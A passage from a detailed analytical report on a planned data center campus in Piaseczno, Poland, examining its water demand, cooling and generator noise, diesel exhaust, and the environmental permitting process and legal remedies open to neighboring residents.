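| 3 a.m., campus draws 48 an hour | 68 | 3.4 |

In the second, third and last rows, the campus draws the same 286 cubic meters of water a day. In the second, it draws the water evenly over the day. In the third, it draws all of it during eight hot hours that run into the evening, and upstairs showers would barely work. In the last, it fills a tank over six hours at night, and nobody would notice.

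The real effect may well be smaller. Most networks have several mains, and pumps can often raise the pressure when demand is high. If the campus connects to a different main from most of Józefosław, the water pressure for evening showers there might hardly change. But the example shows why the promise of low yearly consumption doesn't address the residents' complaint. In this model, a campus that used 5,200 cubic meters a year, all on hot days and into the evening, would inconvenience its neighbors more than one that used 104,000 at night.

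The timing of demand also affects the comparison with a housing estate. Residents of an estate cook and shower at the same time as everyone else. An estate that used 286 cubic meters a day would take perhaps 24 an hour at the evening peak, twice as much as a campus that used the same daily amount at a steady rate. The estate would reduce the neighbors' water pressure more than the steady campus would, but less than a campus that draws its water mainly on hot afternoons and evenings.

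The developer OKAM wants to build such an estate on 11 hectares in the middle of Józefosław, on the site of a former Vantiva factory, with buildings up to 15.5 meters tall. Piaseczno's councilors were due to decide on September 23 whether to begin formal negotiations. As a guess at the scale, a thousand flats with two people in each would use about 190 cubic meters of water a day. A review of the data center alone would miss a large part of the new demand.

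### The petition and possible remedies

Residents petitioned for a review of the network's capacity because of the new housing estates, according to *Polish data centre development sparks water use fears*. Oladimeji mentions the petition right after the fears about the campus, which makes it look like a response to the project. The two accounts could both be right if the petition covered both the housing and the campus, but it may have started as a complaint about housing.

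It is unclear whether the waterworks has replied to the petition or plans to enlarge the network. It is also unclear what figures the developer gave residents who asked about water at the September meeting that Super Express covered. The station that one resident remembers the mayor promising would be the obvious upgrade, if it was ever planned.

In the waterworks' favor, Polish law obliges a utility to connect a new customer only if it is technically able to supply the water. The waterworks gave *Gazeta Wyborcza* a specific number, so it had presumably looked at the developer's request and may have found that the network could cope. It is unclear whether it also counted the estates planned nearby, which matters because several projects that are each reasonable to approve can together overload the same pipe.

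A review would first have to find out why the pressure drops. If it drops at the same hour every evening, whatever the weather, the cause is probably narrow pipes or weak pumps. If it drops mainly after several hot days, the wells or the treatment plant may not be able to refill the storage tanks overnight. Complaints about low pressure every evening between 7 and 10 suggest a problem with the pipes or pumps. A protester also told Super Express about summer appeals to save water, which suggest that supply may be short as well, though a utility might make such appeals just to reduce the evening peak.

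If the pipes are too narrow, the waterworks could lay a larger main or install booster pumps. If the supply is short, a new well would help. A cheaper option would be for the developer to build a drinking water tank and fill it at night. A tank holding one peak day's supply would measure about ten by ten meters and be three meters deep, which is small next to four data center buildings. The waterworks could also agree with the developer on a maximum hourly flow, or on hours when the campus draws nothing. Changing when the campus draws water would help only if the main problem is the pipes. If the supply is short in a heat wave, drawing water for the campus at night would leave less for the network's own tanks.

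### What the rainwater tank can offset

The planned tank for rain and melted snow would hold 1,102 cubic meters. A full tank would cover the campus's peak demand of 286 cubic meters a day for less than four days.

Rain could refill the tank, but not reliably. Warsaw gets about 550 millimeters of rain and snow a year, which comes to about 25,000 cubic meters on the 45,305-square-meter site. The drains might catch 20,000 of that. This is about a fifth of what the campus would use in a year if it drew its maximum every day, and nearly four times what it would use if it evaporated water on only 18 days. But heat waves are usually dry, and in one lasting two weeks, the tank would be empty before the end of the first week.

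The developer may not plan to use the rainwater for cooling. According to *Polish data centre development sparks water use fears*, it will go to the sewer or to the site's greenery. Watering the greenery with rain would save drinking water, but only the roughly 20 cubic meters that the plants need on a dry day.

The tank's size also suggests that its main purpose is to prevent flooding. Its volume equals 24 millimeters of rain over the whole site, about what falls in a heavy summer storm. Roofs and paving shed water much faster than the ground they replace, so developers build such tanks to hold storm water and release it slowly. The tank should be nearly empty when a storm arrives, which conflicts with keeping it as full as possible to supply water. One tank can do both jobs if the operator divides it or watches the weather forecast, but then less than the full 1,102 cubic meters is available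 for either.

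## Noise and exhaust from cooling equipment and diesel generators

Saving water can make a data center louder. A cooling system that evaporates no water has to blow more air past its radiators to remove the same heat, so it needs more fans or faster ones. If Sien Real cut the campus's water use to almost nothing, the neighbors might hear more fan noise at night.

Fans and chillers (the machines that cool the circulating liquid) run day and night and are loudest in hot weather. Diesel generators are silent for nearly the whole year but very loud during tests and power cuts. Polish limits apply to average noise, and averaging lowers the measured level of a short roar much more than that of a constant hum.

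### The Polish limits

Engineers measure noise in decibels, on a logarithmic scale. An increase of three decibels doubles the sound energy, and an increase of ten sounds roughly twice as loud. A quiet library is about 40 decibels. Most measurements use A-weighting, which gives less weight to low-pitched sound because people hear it less well.

Polish regulations limit the noise from a site like this one to 50 decibels by day and 40 at night (10 p.m. to 6 a.m.) on land with detached houses. The limits are 55 and 45 for blocks of flats and for land that mixes housing with services. The limit depends on the type of land the neighbors live on, which the local zoning plan normally determines. If the plan marks the plots along Energetyczna Street for housing and services, the limits there are five decibels higher than for ordinary detached houses.

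The daytime limit applies to the average over the eight noisiest consecutive hours, and the night limit to the noisiest single hour. Half an hour of loud noise can therefore exceed the night limit even if the same noise would be legal during the day.

### The reported prediction of 39.9 decibels

A skeptical Wykop user wrote that the predicted noise level is 39.9 decibels and the limit is 40. That limit matches the night value for detached houses, which makes the claim more credible. But the claim is second-hand, and the user doesn't say which house or which machines the prediction covers.

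Plenty of honest studies probably produce results this close to the limit, a fraction of a decibel below it. Engineers calculate the noise with software, and if the level at a house is above the limit, they add a screen or choose a quieter machine and run the model again. Every improvement costs money, so they have little reason to continue once all the houses pass.

The user also asked why the figure had no margin of error. ISO 9613-2, the usual international method for calculating outdoor noise, is accurate to within about three decibels. If errors in both directions are equally likely, a site with a predicted level of 39.9 decibels has almost an even chance of exceeding 40. The chance is much smaller if the engineers assumed that every fan runs at full speed all night.

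To check this, residents would need a list of the machines in the analysis, with the noise and running hours the engineers assumed for each. Such studies can be detailed. Dadlez, Kapica and Gnatkowska (2022), in *Raport o oddziaływaniu przedsięwzięcia na środowisko*, assessed a data center that the developer Panattoni planned at Sękocin Stary, southwest of Warsaw. They modeled the terrain in three dimensions with the noise program CadnaA and considered construction, operation and demolition separately.

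### How the noise adds up and fades

Manufacturers state a machine's sound power level, which describes how much sound it gives off in total, regardless of where the listener stands. For N identical machines, the total is

L = L₁ + 10 log₁₀ N

where L₁ is the level of one machine. Two machines are three decibels louder than one, and ten machines are ten decibels louder.

In the open, the sound level drops by about six decibels each time the distance from the source doubles. At r meters from machines standing on a hard surface, the level is roughly L − 20 log₁₀ r − 8, where L is the machines' combined sound power level in decibels.

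If the campus had 50 outdoor cooling units, each with a sound power level of 90 decibels, together they would produce 90 + 17 = 107 decibels. At 100 meters, the level would be 107 − 40 − 8 = 59 decibels, far above the night limit. The number of units and their sound power level are assumptions, and neither comes from the project's file or the Sękocin Stary report.

The table adds two common remedies: a screen that removes 12 decibels, and slowing the fans to 70 percent of full speed at night, which removes about 8 more.

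| Distance from the units (meters) | No screen, full speed (dB) | Screen, full speed (dB) | Screen, slower fans (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 65 | 53 | 45 |
| 100 | 59 | 47 | 39 |
| 200 | 53 | 41 | 33 |
| 300 | 49 | 37 | 30 |

In this example, the noise at a house 100 meters away is just within the night limit, but only while the fans run slowly. On hot nights, when the fans have to speed up and people are likely to have their windows open, it rises to 47 decibels, which is over the limit. One of the residents who spoke to Super Express lives about 300 meters away, where the noise would be within the limit even on hot nights.

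The calculation treats all 50 units as if they stood in one place, which doesn't work for the closest houses, where the nearest machine matters most. A single 90-decibel unit 35 meters from a window would produce 51 decibels, as much as 33 such units at 200 meters. The level would be lower if 35 meters is only the distance to the site boundary. Moving a few units to the far side of a roof might help the first row of houses more than removing dozens of distant ones.

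The same arithmetic applies to the second data center planned nearby. If each site produced 39.9 decibels at the same house, together they would produce 42.9. Each site would meet the limit, but the resident would get twice as much sound energy as from one site alone. Few houses are equally exposed to both sites, though, and a site that is ten decibels quieter than the other at a given house adds less than half a decibel there.

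### Screens, slower fans and low-frequency hum

Polish authorities require noise screens. Urząd Miasta Łodzi (2025), the city office of Łódź, ordered one at least four meters high on the roof of a server building to meet the site's noise limits. The panels must have a sound insulation rating of at least 20 decibels, so at most about one percent of the sound energy passes through them.

The neighbors don't get the full 20-decibel reduction, because sound also bends over the top of the screen, and low-pitched sound bends more. By a standard formula, a screen that lengthens the sound's path by half a meter removes about 18 decibels at 1,000 hertz, a fairly high whistle, but only about 9 at 100 hertz, a deep hum.

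The layout of the buildings can also block noise. *Decyzja Nr 10/2025* (Wójt Gminy Nadarzyn, 2025), an environmental decision by the head of Nadarzyn municipality, describes a data center that a company plans to build at Kajetany, southwest of Warsaw. Its coolers and fans would sit on a platform between two blocks of server rooms, which should shield the surroundings on two sides. The site borders industrial and undeveloped plots, so the designers had less need to protect neighbors than they would on Energetyczna Street.

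Slower fans are often better still. Halving a fan's speed cuts its noise by about 15 decibels. An operator could replace each fan with two that run at half speed and together move the same amount of air. The second fan adds 3 decibels, so the pair is about 12 decibels quieter than the original. But twice as many fans cost more and take up more of the roof.

Transformers are harder to quiet. They hum at 100 hertz because the current in the Polish grid alternates 50 times a second, and their steel cores vibrate twice in each cycle. A-weighting subtracts 19 decibels at that pitch, so a hum of 55 decibels counts as only 36. Walls and closed windows also block low sounds less well than high ones. Someone in bed may therefore hear the hum even if the site complies with the 40-decibel limit. Measurements at homes near a running data center with similar equipment would show how serious this is, if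 they separated the noise by pitch instead of giving one overall figure such as 39.9 decibels.

### How loud the generators would be

A large generator in a soundproofed container often produces about 75 decibels at seven meters. The noise would fall to 61 decibels at 35 meters and 52 at 100 meters. If the operator tested one engine for half an hour during the day, the eight-hour average would be 12 decibels lower, at 49 decibels at 35 meters and 40 at 100 meters. Both averages are within the daytime limit of 50, although the 61 decibels during the test would interrupt a conversation in a garden 35 meters away. A second half-hour test on the same day would raise the average at 35 meters to 52, above the limit.

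With 49 engines, the test schedule matters a lot. If the operator ran each engine for half an hour a month, it would run 588 tests a year. Testing the engines one at a time would take 294 hours a year, with an average of more than two tests per working day. Testing them all together would take only six hours a year, but would be 17 decibels louder than testing one. Neighbors might prefer tests of small groups of engines on fixed weekday afternoons, because they would know when to close their windows.

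If the power failed at night, 49 such engines at an average distance of 100 meters would produce about 69 decibels, roughly as loud as a vacuum cleaner in the same room. An ordinary noise screen would not reduce that to 40 decibels. Noise studies often leave out power cuts because they are rare and unplanned. Leaving them out is defensible if an outage lasts an hour every few years, but less so if the engines run for days.

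The wójt (head) of Lesznowola, a municipality next to Piaseczno, describes a development with up to five generators that run only during outages and periodic technical checks. With spaces for up to 250 trucks and vans, it resembles the warehouses that data center developers compare their projects with. The Sien Real campus would have 49 engines, almost ten times as many. A description like Lesznowola's also omits how long the checks may last, which would be worth specifying for that many engines.

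### What 118 megawatts means

Oladimeji's figure of 118 megawatts for the 49 generators could mean the electricity they can produce or the energy in the fuel they burn. A large diesel engine turns about 40 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity, so the two readings differ by a factor of about 2.5.

The environmental documents also list four diesel tanks of 320 cubic meters each, 1,280 cubic meters in total. Diesel contains about 10 megawatt-hours of energy per cubic meter, so full tanks hold about 12,700 megawatt-hours. The table shows the results for each reading. For the IT load, the calculation assumes that cooling and losses add 30 percent to the servers' demand, and that the number of spare generators is between one per building and a quarter of the total.

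| | If 118 MW is electrical output | If 118 MW is fuel input |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical output of all generators (MW) | 118 | 47 |
| Fuel input at full power (MW) | 295 | 118 |
| Running time on full tanks (hours) | 43 | 108 |
| Likely IT load (MW) | 68 to 83 | 27 to 33 |

The size of the engines suggests that the 118-megawatt figure is electrical output. Split among 49 engines, it comes to 2.4 megawatts each, which is what a standard 3,000-kilovolt-ampere generator delivers at its usual rating. The engines planned at Kajetany are similar, at 2.2 megawatts each. If the figure were fuel input, each Piaseczno engine would produce slightly under one megawatt, and it would be odd for a large campus to buy and maintain so many small engines.

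However, Polish environmental rules classify combustion plants by fuel input, so a figure from an environmental document could easily be fuel input too. The size of the site also fits fuel input better. Kajetany has 17.6 megawatts of generators on 1.94 hectares, or about 9 megawatts per hectare. The Piaseczno campus would have 10 megawatts per hectare if its figure is fuel input and 26 if it is electrical output. The higher density is still possible with taller buildings or AI hardware.

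The size of the fuel tanks doesn't settle the question. The plans for Kajetany include about 300 cubic meters of fuel, enough to run all eight generators at full power for nearly 70 hours. That is between the two results for Piaseczno, and operators commonly store enough for one to three days. On balance, electrical output seems somewhat more likely, but the model or fuel consumption of the engines would be stronger evidence.

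Even at the low estimate of 27 megawatts of IT load, the campus would be almost five times as large as the average data center in Warsaw, which has less than 6 megawatts, going by Warsaw Business Journal's figures. At 83 megawatts, it would be about fifteen times as large.

### The grid connection

It is unclear how much grid power the campus has secured, or whether it has a signed connection agreement. The campus would need roughly 35 to 43 megawatts, including cooling and losses, on the low reading and 88 to 108 megawatts on the high reading.

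At the end of 2025, data centers in the Warsaw area had grid connections totaling 157 megawatts, and further agreements already exceeded 500 megawatts, according to *Energia dla cyfrowej Warszawy* (2026), a press release from Stoen Operator, which runs Warsaw's distribution grid. On the low reading, the campus would need about a quarter as much power as all the data centers connected by then, and on the high reading, more than half as much.

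Stoen also says that such development has to be planned many years ahead. Piaseczno is outside Warsaw, where another company, PGE Dystrybucja, generally runs the local grid, so Stoen's agreements may not cover the campus. Either way, a site this size would normally connect to a 110-kilovolt line through its own substation, whose transformers would be another source of hum.

If the data halls were ready before the grid connection, the operator might want to run the diesel engines for weeks or months, which could directly affect the neighbors. Nothing suggests that Sien Real plans this, but the possibility is a good reason to limit the engines' operating hours rather than rely on their description as "backup".

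Residents also worry about the heat. At full load, the data center would release about 800 to 2,400 watts per square meter around the clock, averaged over the whole site, compared with perhaps 900 from the midday sun in June. Nearby gardens should get only a small part of this heat, because warm air rises, especially when fans blow it upward from a roof, and mixes with the air above. On a still summer night, though, it might be noticeable.

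### Exhaust from tests and power cuts

Diesel exhaust contains nitrogen oxides, which form when the heat in the cylinders makes nitrogen and oxygen from the air react. One of them, nitrogen dioxide, irritates the airways and can worsen asthma. Exhaust also contains soot, fine particles of partly burned fuel that people can breathe deep into their lungs. Engines produce more soot per unit of energy when they are cold or lightly loaded, as they often are during short tests.

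This rough estimate assumes that the engines just meet the American standard for large emergency generators, which allows about 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides (counted together with unburned fuel) and 0.2 grams of particles per kilowatt-hour, and that the operator runs each engine for half an hour a month at half power. If 118 megawatts is electrical output, a year of tests would release about 2.3 tonnes of nitrogen oxides and 70 kilograms of particles. If it is fuel input, the amounts would be 0.9 tonnes and 28 kilograms.

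A diesel car that emits 0.2 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometer and drives 10,000 kilometers a year releases two kilograms. On the high estimate, a year of generator tests would release about the same amount as 1,100 such cars. That is a lot for one street but not for a municipality on the edge of Warsaw, where many thousands of cars pass through every day.

Eight hours at full power would release 6 tonnes of nitrogen oxides on the high reading and 2.4 on the low one. Either amount is more than twice what a year of tests would release. If a power cut lasted until the tanks were empty, the engines would release about 33 tonnes of nitrogen oxides and a tonne of particles. The total is the same on both readings because the tanks hold the same amount of fuel, but the engines would burn it in less than two days on the high reading and in four and a half on the low one. Such a long outage is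 very unlikely. A site on a high-voltage line loses power much less often than a house, since most faults occur on local lines.

Air pollution at a particular home depends on the wind, the height of the chimneys and how many engines run at once, so yearly totals are a poor guide to it. EU law limits nitrogen dioxide to 200 micrograms per cubic meter averaged over an hour. An area may currently exceed this limit in up to 18 hours a year, but from 2030 in only three. The campus should be finished in 2029, so it would operate almost entirely under the stricter rule. Running all 49 engines together on a still day might push the hourly average above the limit, while running a few on a windy afternoon probably wouldn't.

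Exhaust from taller chimneys has more time to mix with clean air before it reaches the ground. Each of the eight generators at Kajetany is to have a chimney up to about 15 meters high. For Sękocin Stary, Dadlez and colleagues calculated the highest concentrations of nitrogen dioxide and fine particles, taking into account Warsaw's usual winds and the fuel the backup equipment would burn. The same calculation for Piaseczno would answer the residents' question about exhaust.

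Operators can also clean the exhaust. A catalyst that uses a urea solution can remove around 90 percent of the nitrogen oxides, and a filter can catch most of the soot. But the catalyst works only when hot, and a half-hour test at low power may be nearly over before it heats up. The catalyst would help most in a long power cut, when the engines pollute most. It is unclear whether the Piaseczno generators will have either device.

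### Permitted hours and the 50-megawatt threshold

The EU limits nitrogen oxides from engines with a fuel input of 1 to 50 megawatts, which includes each engine on the campus on either reading. However, member states may exempt new engines that run for no more than 500 hours a year, averaged over three years, and backup generators almost never run that long.

The exemption is generous for a site with this many engines. If all 49 ran at full power for 500 hours, they would release about 380 tonnes of nitrogen oxides by the high estimate, more than 160 times the amount estimated for a year of tests. The running hours permitted in the campus's own documents therefore matter more than the EU limit.

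Stricter rules apply to combustion installations with a total fuel input of 50 megawatts or more. The Industrial Emissions Directive requires their operators to hold an integrated permit covering air pollution, noise, waste and other effects. Backup engines can count toward the total, and Ireland's environmental regulator has licensed large data centers for this reason.

The campus has a total fuel input of either 118 or about 295 megawatts, depending on how one reads the 118-megawatt figure. Both are above the 50-megawatt threshold, so it should need an integrated permit if the authorities treat all the generators as one installation. If they treated each of the four buildings separately, and the engines were evenly divided, each building would have a fuel input of about 74 megawatts on the higher reading but only about 30, below the threshold, on the lower one. Separate treatment would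 be harder to justify if the buildings share an operator, fuel pipes or a power system. It is unclear whether Sien Real or a future operator has applied for an integrated permit, or how the authorities classify the site.

The meaning of the 118 megawatts could also affect whether the campus needs a full environmental assessment, which Polish rules always require for combustion plants with a fuel input of at least 300 megawatts. If the figure is electrical output, the campus would be just below that threshold with engines that are 40 percent efficient and just above it at 39 percent.

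### Storing the diesel

The four tanks would hold about 1,075 tonnes of diesel when full, less than half of the 2,500 tonnes at which EU rules on major industrial accidents start to apply to diesel. Leaks into the soil and groundwater are more likely than an explosion, because diesel doesn't ignite easily at ordinary temperatures.

Other authorities have set conditions on fuel storage. Urząd Miasta Łodzi required reinforced concrete slabs under the tanks and flexible double-walled pipes with built-in leak monitoring. Wójt Gminy Nadarzyn required sealed foundations and leak detection between the two walls of each tank. The Kajetany site also divides its fuel among 12 tanks, so a single failure there could release at most 25 cubic meters, while one failed tank in Piaseczno could release 320 unless a second wall or a basin around it caught the fuel.

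## How the project was approved and what can still be challenged

The leak detectors at Kajetany are a condition of that site's environmental decision, one of several rulings a developer in Poland needs before building. Neighbors have different rights at each stage, and most of those rights expire within weeks.

### From the zoning plan to the building permit

The municipal council publishes a draft of the local zoning plan, which anyone may comment on, and then adopts the plan as binding law. Once the plan is adopted, only someone whose own legal interest it infringes, usually a landowner, can challenge it in an administrative court. If no plan covers a plot, the mayor sets development conditions for that plot individually.

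A zoning plan can be much older than the project it allows. Nadarzyn's council zoned the Kajetany plot for services in October 2012, and the developer applied to build a data center there in December 2024. The head of Nadarzyn commune (wójt) found that the building complied with the plan. The public had its broadest chance to influence the land's use in 2012, when the question was only whether to allow "services".

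The next step is screening, which decides whether a project needs a full environmental assessment. A 2019 government regulation lists projects that always need one and others that may. Combustion plants always need one if their fuel input is at least 300 megawatts, and they go through screening if it is at least 25. The regulation has no category for data centers, so officials classify them by their parts. Kajetany fell under the regulation because of its underground fuel tanks. A small data center with little fuel might not have to go through the procedure at all.

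The mayor (or the wójt, in a rural municipality like Nadarzyn) usually runs the screening. He asks the regional director for environmental protection, the sanitary inspector and the state water company Wody Polskie whether the project needs a full assessment. If the site requires an integrated permit, he also asks the authority that issues it. He doesn't have to follow any of these opinions.

If he orders a full assessment, the developer has to commission a report on the project's effects. Anyone, wherever they live, then has 30 days to comment, and the project can't go ahead without the regional director's consent.

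The procedure ends in an environmental decision, with or without a full assessment. The mayor must refuse the project if it conflicts with the local zoning plan, or if the regional director withholds consent after a full assessment. Mayor Putkiewicz could therefore argue, with some justification, that he had little room to refuse the campus if the plan allowed it and no other authority objected. However, he could still have ordered a full assessment.

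The parties to the case can appeal to the local government appeals board within 14 days. If they lose, they have 30 days to go to an administrative court.

The starosta, the head of the county, issues the building permit. He checks the design against the plan and the environmental decision, so by then it is late to argue that a data center doesn't belong on the plot. The parties to the proceeding are the investor and the owners of land where the new building would legally restrict construction, for example through fire-safety distances. Someone who would only hear the fans may not qualify. The parties can appeal to the voivode, the government's representative in the region, again within 14 days.

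### Screening at Kajetany and Tarczyn

Two data centers near Warsaw received environmental decisions in 2025 without a full assessment. The one in Tarczyn belongs to the state's National Data Processing Center, and a 2023 special act gave the case to the regional director for environmental protection (Regionalny Dyrektor Ochrony Środowiska w Warszawie) instead of the mayor. The director's *Decyzja o środowiskowych uwarunkowaniach* (2025) places the project in seven categories of the regulation, including combustion plants and fuel storage.

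| | Kajetany | Tarczyn |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Head of the municipality | Regional director |
| Application | December 12, 2024 | August 8, 2024 |
| Decision | July 18, 2025 | April 14, 2025 |
| Reference number | ROŚ.6220.23.2024.DSZ.8 | WOOŚ-II.420.91.2024.AGO.31 |
| Conditions for construction and operation | 39 | 56, plus noise screens in the design |

Both screenings involved real scrutiny. At Kajetany, the sanitary inspector replied within a week that a full assessment was unnecessary, but Wody Polskie asked the developer to justify how it had classified the project and gave its opinion only in late May. The request was reasonable because the site probably also counted as a combustion plant, though the project would have gone through screening either way. At 40 percent efficiency, the eight planned generators would burn fuel at a rate of about 44 megawatts.

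In Tarczyn, the applicant supplemented its documents 16 times. The sanitary inspector gave an opinion and then confirmed it twice as new material arrived.

The conditions show that a developer can face binding obligations without a full assessment. However, normally only a full assessment allows the authority to order a study after the site opens, comparing the actual noise and pollution with the predictions. Such a study would matter on Energetyczna Street, where the reported noise prediction is barely within the limit.

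No party commented on the Kajetany project before the deadline. This is weak evidence of what the neighbors thought, because the head of the Nadarzyn commune used a provision that allows officials to inform parties by public notice instead of by letter, and most of the adjoining plots were undeveloped. Officials in Piaseczno could cite Kajetany as a precedent for skipping the full assessment, but the comparison is weak. The law requires them to consider a project's scale and the people living nearby, and the Piaseczno campus has houses next to it and six times as many generators. Tarczyn is a better precedent, at least for the size of the project.

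A data center can also undergo a full environmental assessment. Dadlez and colleagues wrote a 95-page report for the one at Sękocin Stary. At Reguły, the developer probably announced warehouses before anyone mentioned a data center. An engineer told Starkowski that this change of plan requires separate permits and an environmental impact assessment. However, the authorities may decide after screening that a full assessment is unnecessary.

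### What can be inferred about the Piaseczno decisions

The zoning of the plot on Energetyczna Street is unclear, as are the dates and reference numbers of the decisions. But the law and the known facts about the campus limit the ways the project could have been approved.

The generators' fuel input is far above 25 megawatts whichever way the figure in the environmental documents is read, so the project needed at least a screening. The special act for the state's data centers doesn't cover a private campus, so the mayor of Piaseczno should have been the one to decide, after consulting the same kinds of authorities as in Nadarzyn. Their answers are unknown.

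The project received "planning approval" in 2024, but that isn't a term in Polish law. It could mean the environmental decision, individual development conditions or the building permit. A developer needs the environmental decision before it can get either of the other two, so in all three cases the environmental decision was issued in 2024 or earlier. It could have been issued later only if "planning approval" refers to the local zoning plan.

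A building permit probably existed by August 2026. Polish law counts site preparation as the start of construction and allows it only on land covered by a building permit or a formal notification. According to WP Finanse, residents learned about the campus from an information board on the fence. If this was the board legally required at building sites, it shows the permit number. The permit might cover only part of the campus, since developers can apply for separate permits for different buildings.

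This also makes the 2027 start that Oladimeji reported less important legally. A building permit lapses if work doesn't begin within three years after it becomes final. If Sien Real got its permit in 2024, the excavation in 2026 would have met that deadline, even if work on the halls starts later.

Residents can check most of this without being parties to the proceedings. Anyone may request environmental documents from a public authority, which normally has a month to provide them. The municipal reference numbers for Kajetany and Tarczyn include 6220, the code that Polish municipalities use for environmental decisions, so the Piaseczno file number should include it too. Poland's building control office runs a public online register of building permits.

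### Whether the law required consultation

Iwona Omelańczuk told Sawka that a data center requires some public consultation. This is true only if the project needs a full assessment. If screening ends without one, the law gives the parties, but not the general public, a chance to speak.

The campus probably didn't go through a full assessment, which would have included 30 days for public comments. Residents remember no consultation. In press accounts, officials defending themselves mention publication in the bulletin but no comment period, which would have been an obvious thing to mention. This isn't proof, because residents could have missed a comment period as they missed the other notices.

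Omelańczuk may still be right for a technical reason. If 118 megawatts is the generators' electrical output and their efficiency is slightly below 40 percent, a full assessment with a public comment period would have been mandatory. The fuel input of all the engines at their rated load, if the file gives it, would show whether they crossed the threshold. Officials might also have counted each of the four buildings separately, which would keep each one below it.

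Even without a full assessment, the municipality had to announce the environmental decision. The environmental assessment act requires the authority to post the announcement in the Public Information Bulletin, at its own office and, in the customary local way, at the planned building site. Regionalny Dyrektor Ochrony Środowiska w Warszawie's *Obwieszczenie* (2025) is one such announcement, made one day after the director approved an access road for another of the state's data centers.

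The officials' claim that everything was in the bulletin isn't a complete defense. According to Super Express, they said at the September meeting that the information had appeared in the bulletin "among other places", which may mean they met all three requirements. A dated record of a notice near Energetyczna Street would support that. If they posted nothing there, residents would have a legal complaint as well as a moral one, though a court might not overturn the decision for that reason alone.

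### The name in the notice

Other data centers near Warsaw had clearer names than Piaseczno's "center for e-commerce services and data processing services". The Kajetany project was called a "data processing center", and the one at Sękocin Stary was called a "data center". The official name of the Tarczyn project lists generators, fuel tanks and glycol tanks, so a neighbor could guess from it that the site might be noisy.

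The Piaseczno project's name puts e-commerce first, which many Poles would associate with a parcel warehouse. The name isn't false, since it also mentions data processing and a data center can serve online shops.

It is unclear whether Sien Real meant to hide anything. A developer without a tenant may prefer a broad name that suits several kinds of customer, or it may copy the terms of the zoning plan. Projects can also be misnamed by accident. The title page of the report by Dadlez and colleagues describes the Sękocin Stary project as a "data center", but the page header describes it as an industrial, warehouse and service complex.

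The applicant proposes the project's name, but it can change during the case. In Tarczyn, the applicant corrected the original name, which placed the building at Kręczki Kaputy, in another municipality. Officials in Piaseczno could presumably have asked for a clearer name too.

The project's name alone probably isn't enough to overturn the decision. A judge could say that anyone who saw "data processing" and had doubts could have opened the file, which lists 49 generators and four large diesel tanks. The name would matter more if the municipality relied on public notices to inform neighboring owners, because a notice should at least let them recognize that the case concerns them.

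### Whether the nearest owners were parties

The residents' best legal argument could be Magdalena Potocka's complaint that the owners in the first row on Energetyczna Street weren't parties to the environmental proceedings. The environmental assessment act gives party status to the owners of land within 100 meters of the project's boundary, and they don't have to prove that they will suffer noise or pollution. Potocka told WP Finanse that the nearest house is about 35 meters from the boundary, so its owner should have been a party.

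However, officials may have treated these owners as parties without the owners noticing. If a case has more than ten parties, the law allows the authority to notify them all by posting a public notice in the bulletin. The notice takes effect after 14 days, whether or not anyone has read it. More than ten people probably own land within 100 meters of a 4.5-hectare suburban site. Potocka says that the residents weren't recognized as parties, but also that the information went into the bulletin, which fits this kind of notice well.

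The developer may also have drawn the project's boundary inside the fence, which would put some houses more than 100 meters from it. But the owner of a house 35 meters from the fence would still be a party unless the boundary was more than 65 meters inside the fence at that point.

The file should contain the area that the municipality used to identify the parties, and the notices it addressed to them. If the first row was inside that area, the owners had 28 days to appeal after the decision was posted (14 for the notice to take effect and 14 for the appeal), and they missed the deadline. If the first row was outside it, the municipality probably made a serious mistake.

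EU law may help neighbors who were left out. In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of Karoline Gruber, an Austrian who owned property next to a planned retail park. The authorities had decided that it needed no full assessment, and Austrian law gave her no way to contest this. The court held that such a decision can't bind neighbors who belong to the "public concerned" and had no chance to challenge it. Owners on Energetyczna Street could cite this ruling in a dispute over the building permit, but the ruling wouldn't help much if they had the right to appeal in 2024 and missed the notice.

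### What residents can still do

The ordinary deadline for appealing the environmental decision has almost certainly passed, but Polish law still allows people to challenge a final decision or to make the developer obey it.

| Remedy | Who can use it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reopening the environmental case | An owner wrongly left out of it | One month after learning of the decision, and no reversal after five years |
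| Annulling the environmental decision | A party, a prosecutor or the appeals board itself | Ten years |
| Annulling the building permit | A party, a prosecutor or the voivode | Five years |
| Appealing a new building permit | A party to that permit | 14 days after delivery |
| Reporting a breach of the conditions | Anyone | None |
| Suing over excessive noise or fumes | An affected owner | None while the nuisance continues |

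Reopening fits Potocka's complaint best, but an owner must request it within a month of learning of the decision. Residents found the documents on the municipality's website around August 2026. For those who understood then that an environmental decision existed, the month ended in September. Anyone who learned of it by November 4, when WP Finanse published Potocka's account, had until December 4 at the latest. An owner who has heard about the construction but not about the decision might still have time.

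Even a successful request may not change much. If nobody appealed the mayor's decision at the time, he would normally reopen the case himself. If the new proceedings could only lead to essentially the same result, he can't reverse the decision and would just declare that he had issued it unlawfully. To get it reversed, residents would also need evidence that a proper procedure might have ended differently, such as an error in the noise analysis.

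Annulment has longer deadlines but requires a more serious defect, such as a gross breach of the law. Polish courts usually treat leaving out a party as a reason to reopen a case, not to annul the decision. Skipping a mandatory full assessment would be a much stronger ground for annulment, which is another reason the generators' fuel input matters. A prosecutor could also object to the decision, but an objection that the mayor left out an owner would need that owner's consent. If the environmental decision were overturned, the building permit would stay in force at first, and someone would have to ask for that case to be reopened too.

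Unlike neighbors, environmental organizations can appeal without owning land nearby, but only if the law requires public participation in the case and they had been active for at least a year before it began. Telepolis' *Polska elektrownia atomowa solą w oku ekologów. Sąd wydał wyrok* describes how the association Bałtyckie S.O.S. contested the environmental decision for Poland's first nuclear power plant, arguing that the applicants had not met formal requirements. A nuclear plant always needs a full assessment, which requires public participation. If the Piaseczno case ended at screening, this route is closed. Potocka's group probably couldn't have used it anyway, since the group seems to have formed after residents discovered the project.

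A lawsuit against the building permit wouldn't stop the work by itself. The court can suspend the permit, but it may require the people suing to deposit money to compensate the investor if the lawsuit fails. For a campus of this size, the deposit could be too large for a few households to afford.

The neighbors may get another chance to challenge the project if Sien Real needs new approvals. A tenant that wants different cooling equipment or more generators could force the company to apply for an amended building permit, and large changes could require a new environmental decision. If the current permit covers only some of the four buildings, the others will need permits too. Owners who watch the online register could then ask for party status in time, instead of arguing about notices from 2024.

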